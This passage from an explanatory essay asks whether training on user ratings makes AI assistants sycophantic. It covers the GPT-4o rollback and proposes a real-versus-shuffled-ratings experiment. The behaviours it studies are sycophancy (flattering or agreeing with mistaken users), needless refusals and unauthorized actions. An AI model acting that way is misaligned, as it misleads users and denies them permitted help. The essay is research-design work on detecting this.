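Rolling back an update allows a comparison of the model's behavior with and without it. When OpenAI restored an earlier GPT-4o, much of the flattery disappeared, which is good evidence that something in the withdrawn update had caused it. But a full rollback removes every change at once. To isolate the effect of the ratings signal, a developer would have to retrain the model with the rest of the update but without that signal.

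One could also compare a developer that starts using ratings with one that doesn't. The usual method subtracts the second developer's change from the first's, so that trends affecting both cancel out. Suppose the first developer's model goes from agreeing with mistaken users 30% of the time to 40%, and the second's goes from 30% to 34%. The estimated effect is 10 − 4 = 6 points. But if 3 of the second developer's 4 points came from training on the first's answers, the true effect is 10 − 1 = 9 points. The method also assumes that the two models would otherwise have changed equally, which is doubtful if the first developer adopted ratings because its assistant was losing customers.

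Even sorting developers into two groups is difficult. Meta's character models learned mainly from trained annotators who ranked responses by how engaging they were. Predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only helped to choose some training examples. Annotators who look for engaging answers may reward the same traits that users do, so a company that makes little direct use of user ratings may still select for popularity. Comparing developers therefore measures differences between whole companies better than it measures the effect of user ratings.

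### A study that a developer could run

A developer could get much closer to the missing counterfactual with its own systems. It would first give outside researchers access to these records:

- the checkpoint from which the next update starts;
- the user ratings, held securely on the company's premises, and the weight of every reward signal;
- test scores and A/B results for all candidates, including rejected ones;
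- the sources of training text borrowed from other models;
- dated notes on what each change was for and why managers released the winner.

The company would then train ten copies from that checkpoint with real user ratings and ten with the same ratings shuffled among similar responses. Everything else, including any training against sycophancy, would be identical. The shuffled group is the neutral condition because its ratings still enter the training but carry no information about which answers people like. The researchers would finalize their tests for sycophancy, needless refusals and unauthorized actions before training starts, then score the trained copies without knowing which group each belonged to.

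Ten copies per group would be enough for a useful answer if runs are reasonably consistent. If scores for agreement with mistaken users varied between copies by a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 1.9 points. Han and colleagues needed 256 processors for one to two days per training run, so 20 similar runs would take roughly 123,000 to 246,000 processor-hours, or about $370,000 to $740,000 at an assumed $3 per hour. A larger commercial model would cost more, but the company could start with a smaller one.

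Next, the company would remove any of the 20 copies that fail its safety checks and run a live A/B test of the rest. This would show whether users return more often to the more agreeable copies and whether the usual release rule would pick one of them. In the Price equation, the effect of choosing among candidates is the gap between the winner's agreeableness score and the average score of the copies it competed with. A single winner might be agreeable by luck, so the relationship between agreeableness and return rates across all the tested copies is more reliable than this one gap.

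Suppose the company's ordinary updates have raised agreement with mistaken users from 30% to 40%. If the copies trained on real ratings average 40% and those trained on shuffled ratings average 33%, the ratings explain about 7 of the 10 points. If both groups average 40%, the ratings probably explain less than 2 points, and the rise must come mostly from something the groups share. That result would be strong evidence against feedback selection through ratings, provided the group trained on real ratings also earned better ratings from new users than the shuffled group did. Otherwise, the signal in the ratings was too weak for the experiment to test their effect.

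The case against selection within this lineage would be stronger still if users returned no more often to the agreeable copies than to the others, and if the release rule didn't favor the agreeable ones. The developer's notes could then help distinguish a deliberate design change from a by-product. If the real-ratings group were less sycophantic than the shuffled group, users' feedback would be pushing the model toward candor.

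The experiment would not cover users moving between companies. Measuring that requires usage shares and test scores for all the competing models. The experiment also couldn't randomize managers' fear of losing customers, so the dated notes would be the main evidence of how competition shaped their goals. The starting checkpoint may already reflect years of earlier feedback. If twenty copies all start with the same sycophantic habits, the experiment can measure what this year's ratings add, but finding out where those habits came from would require a much older checkpoint.
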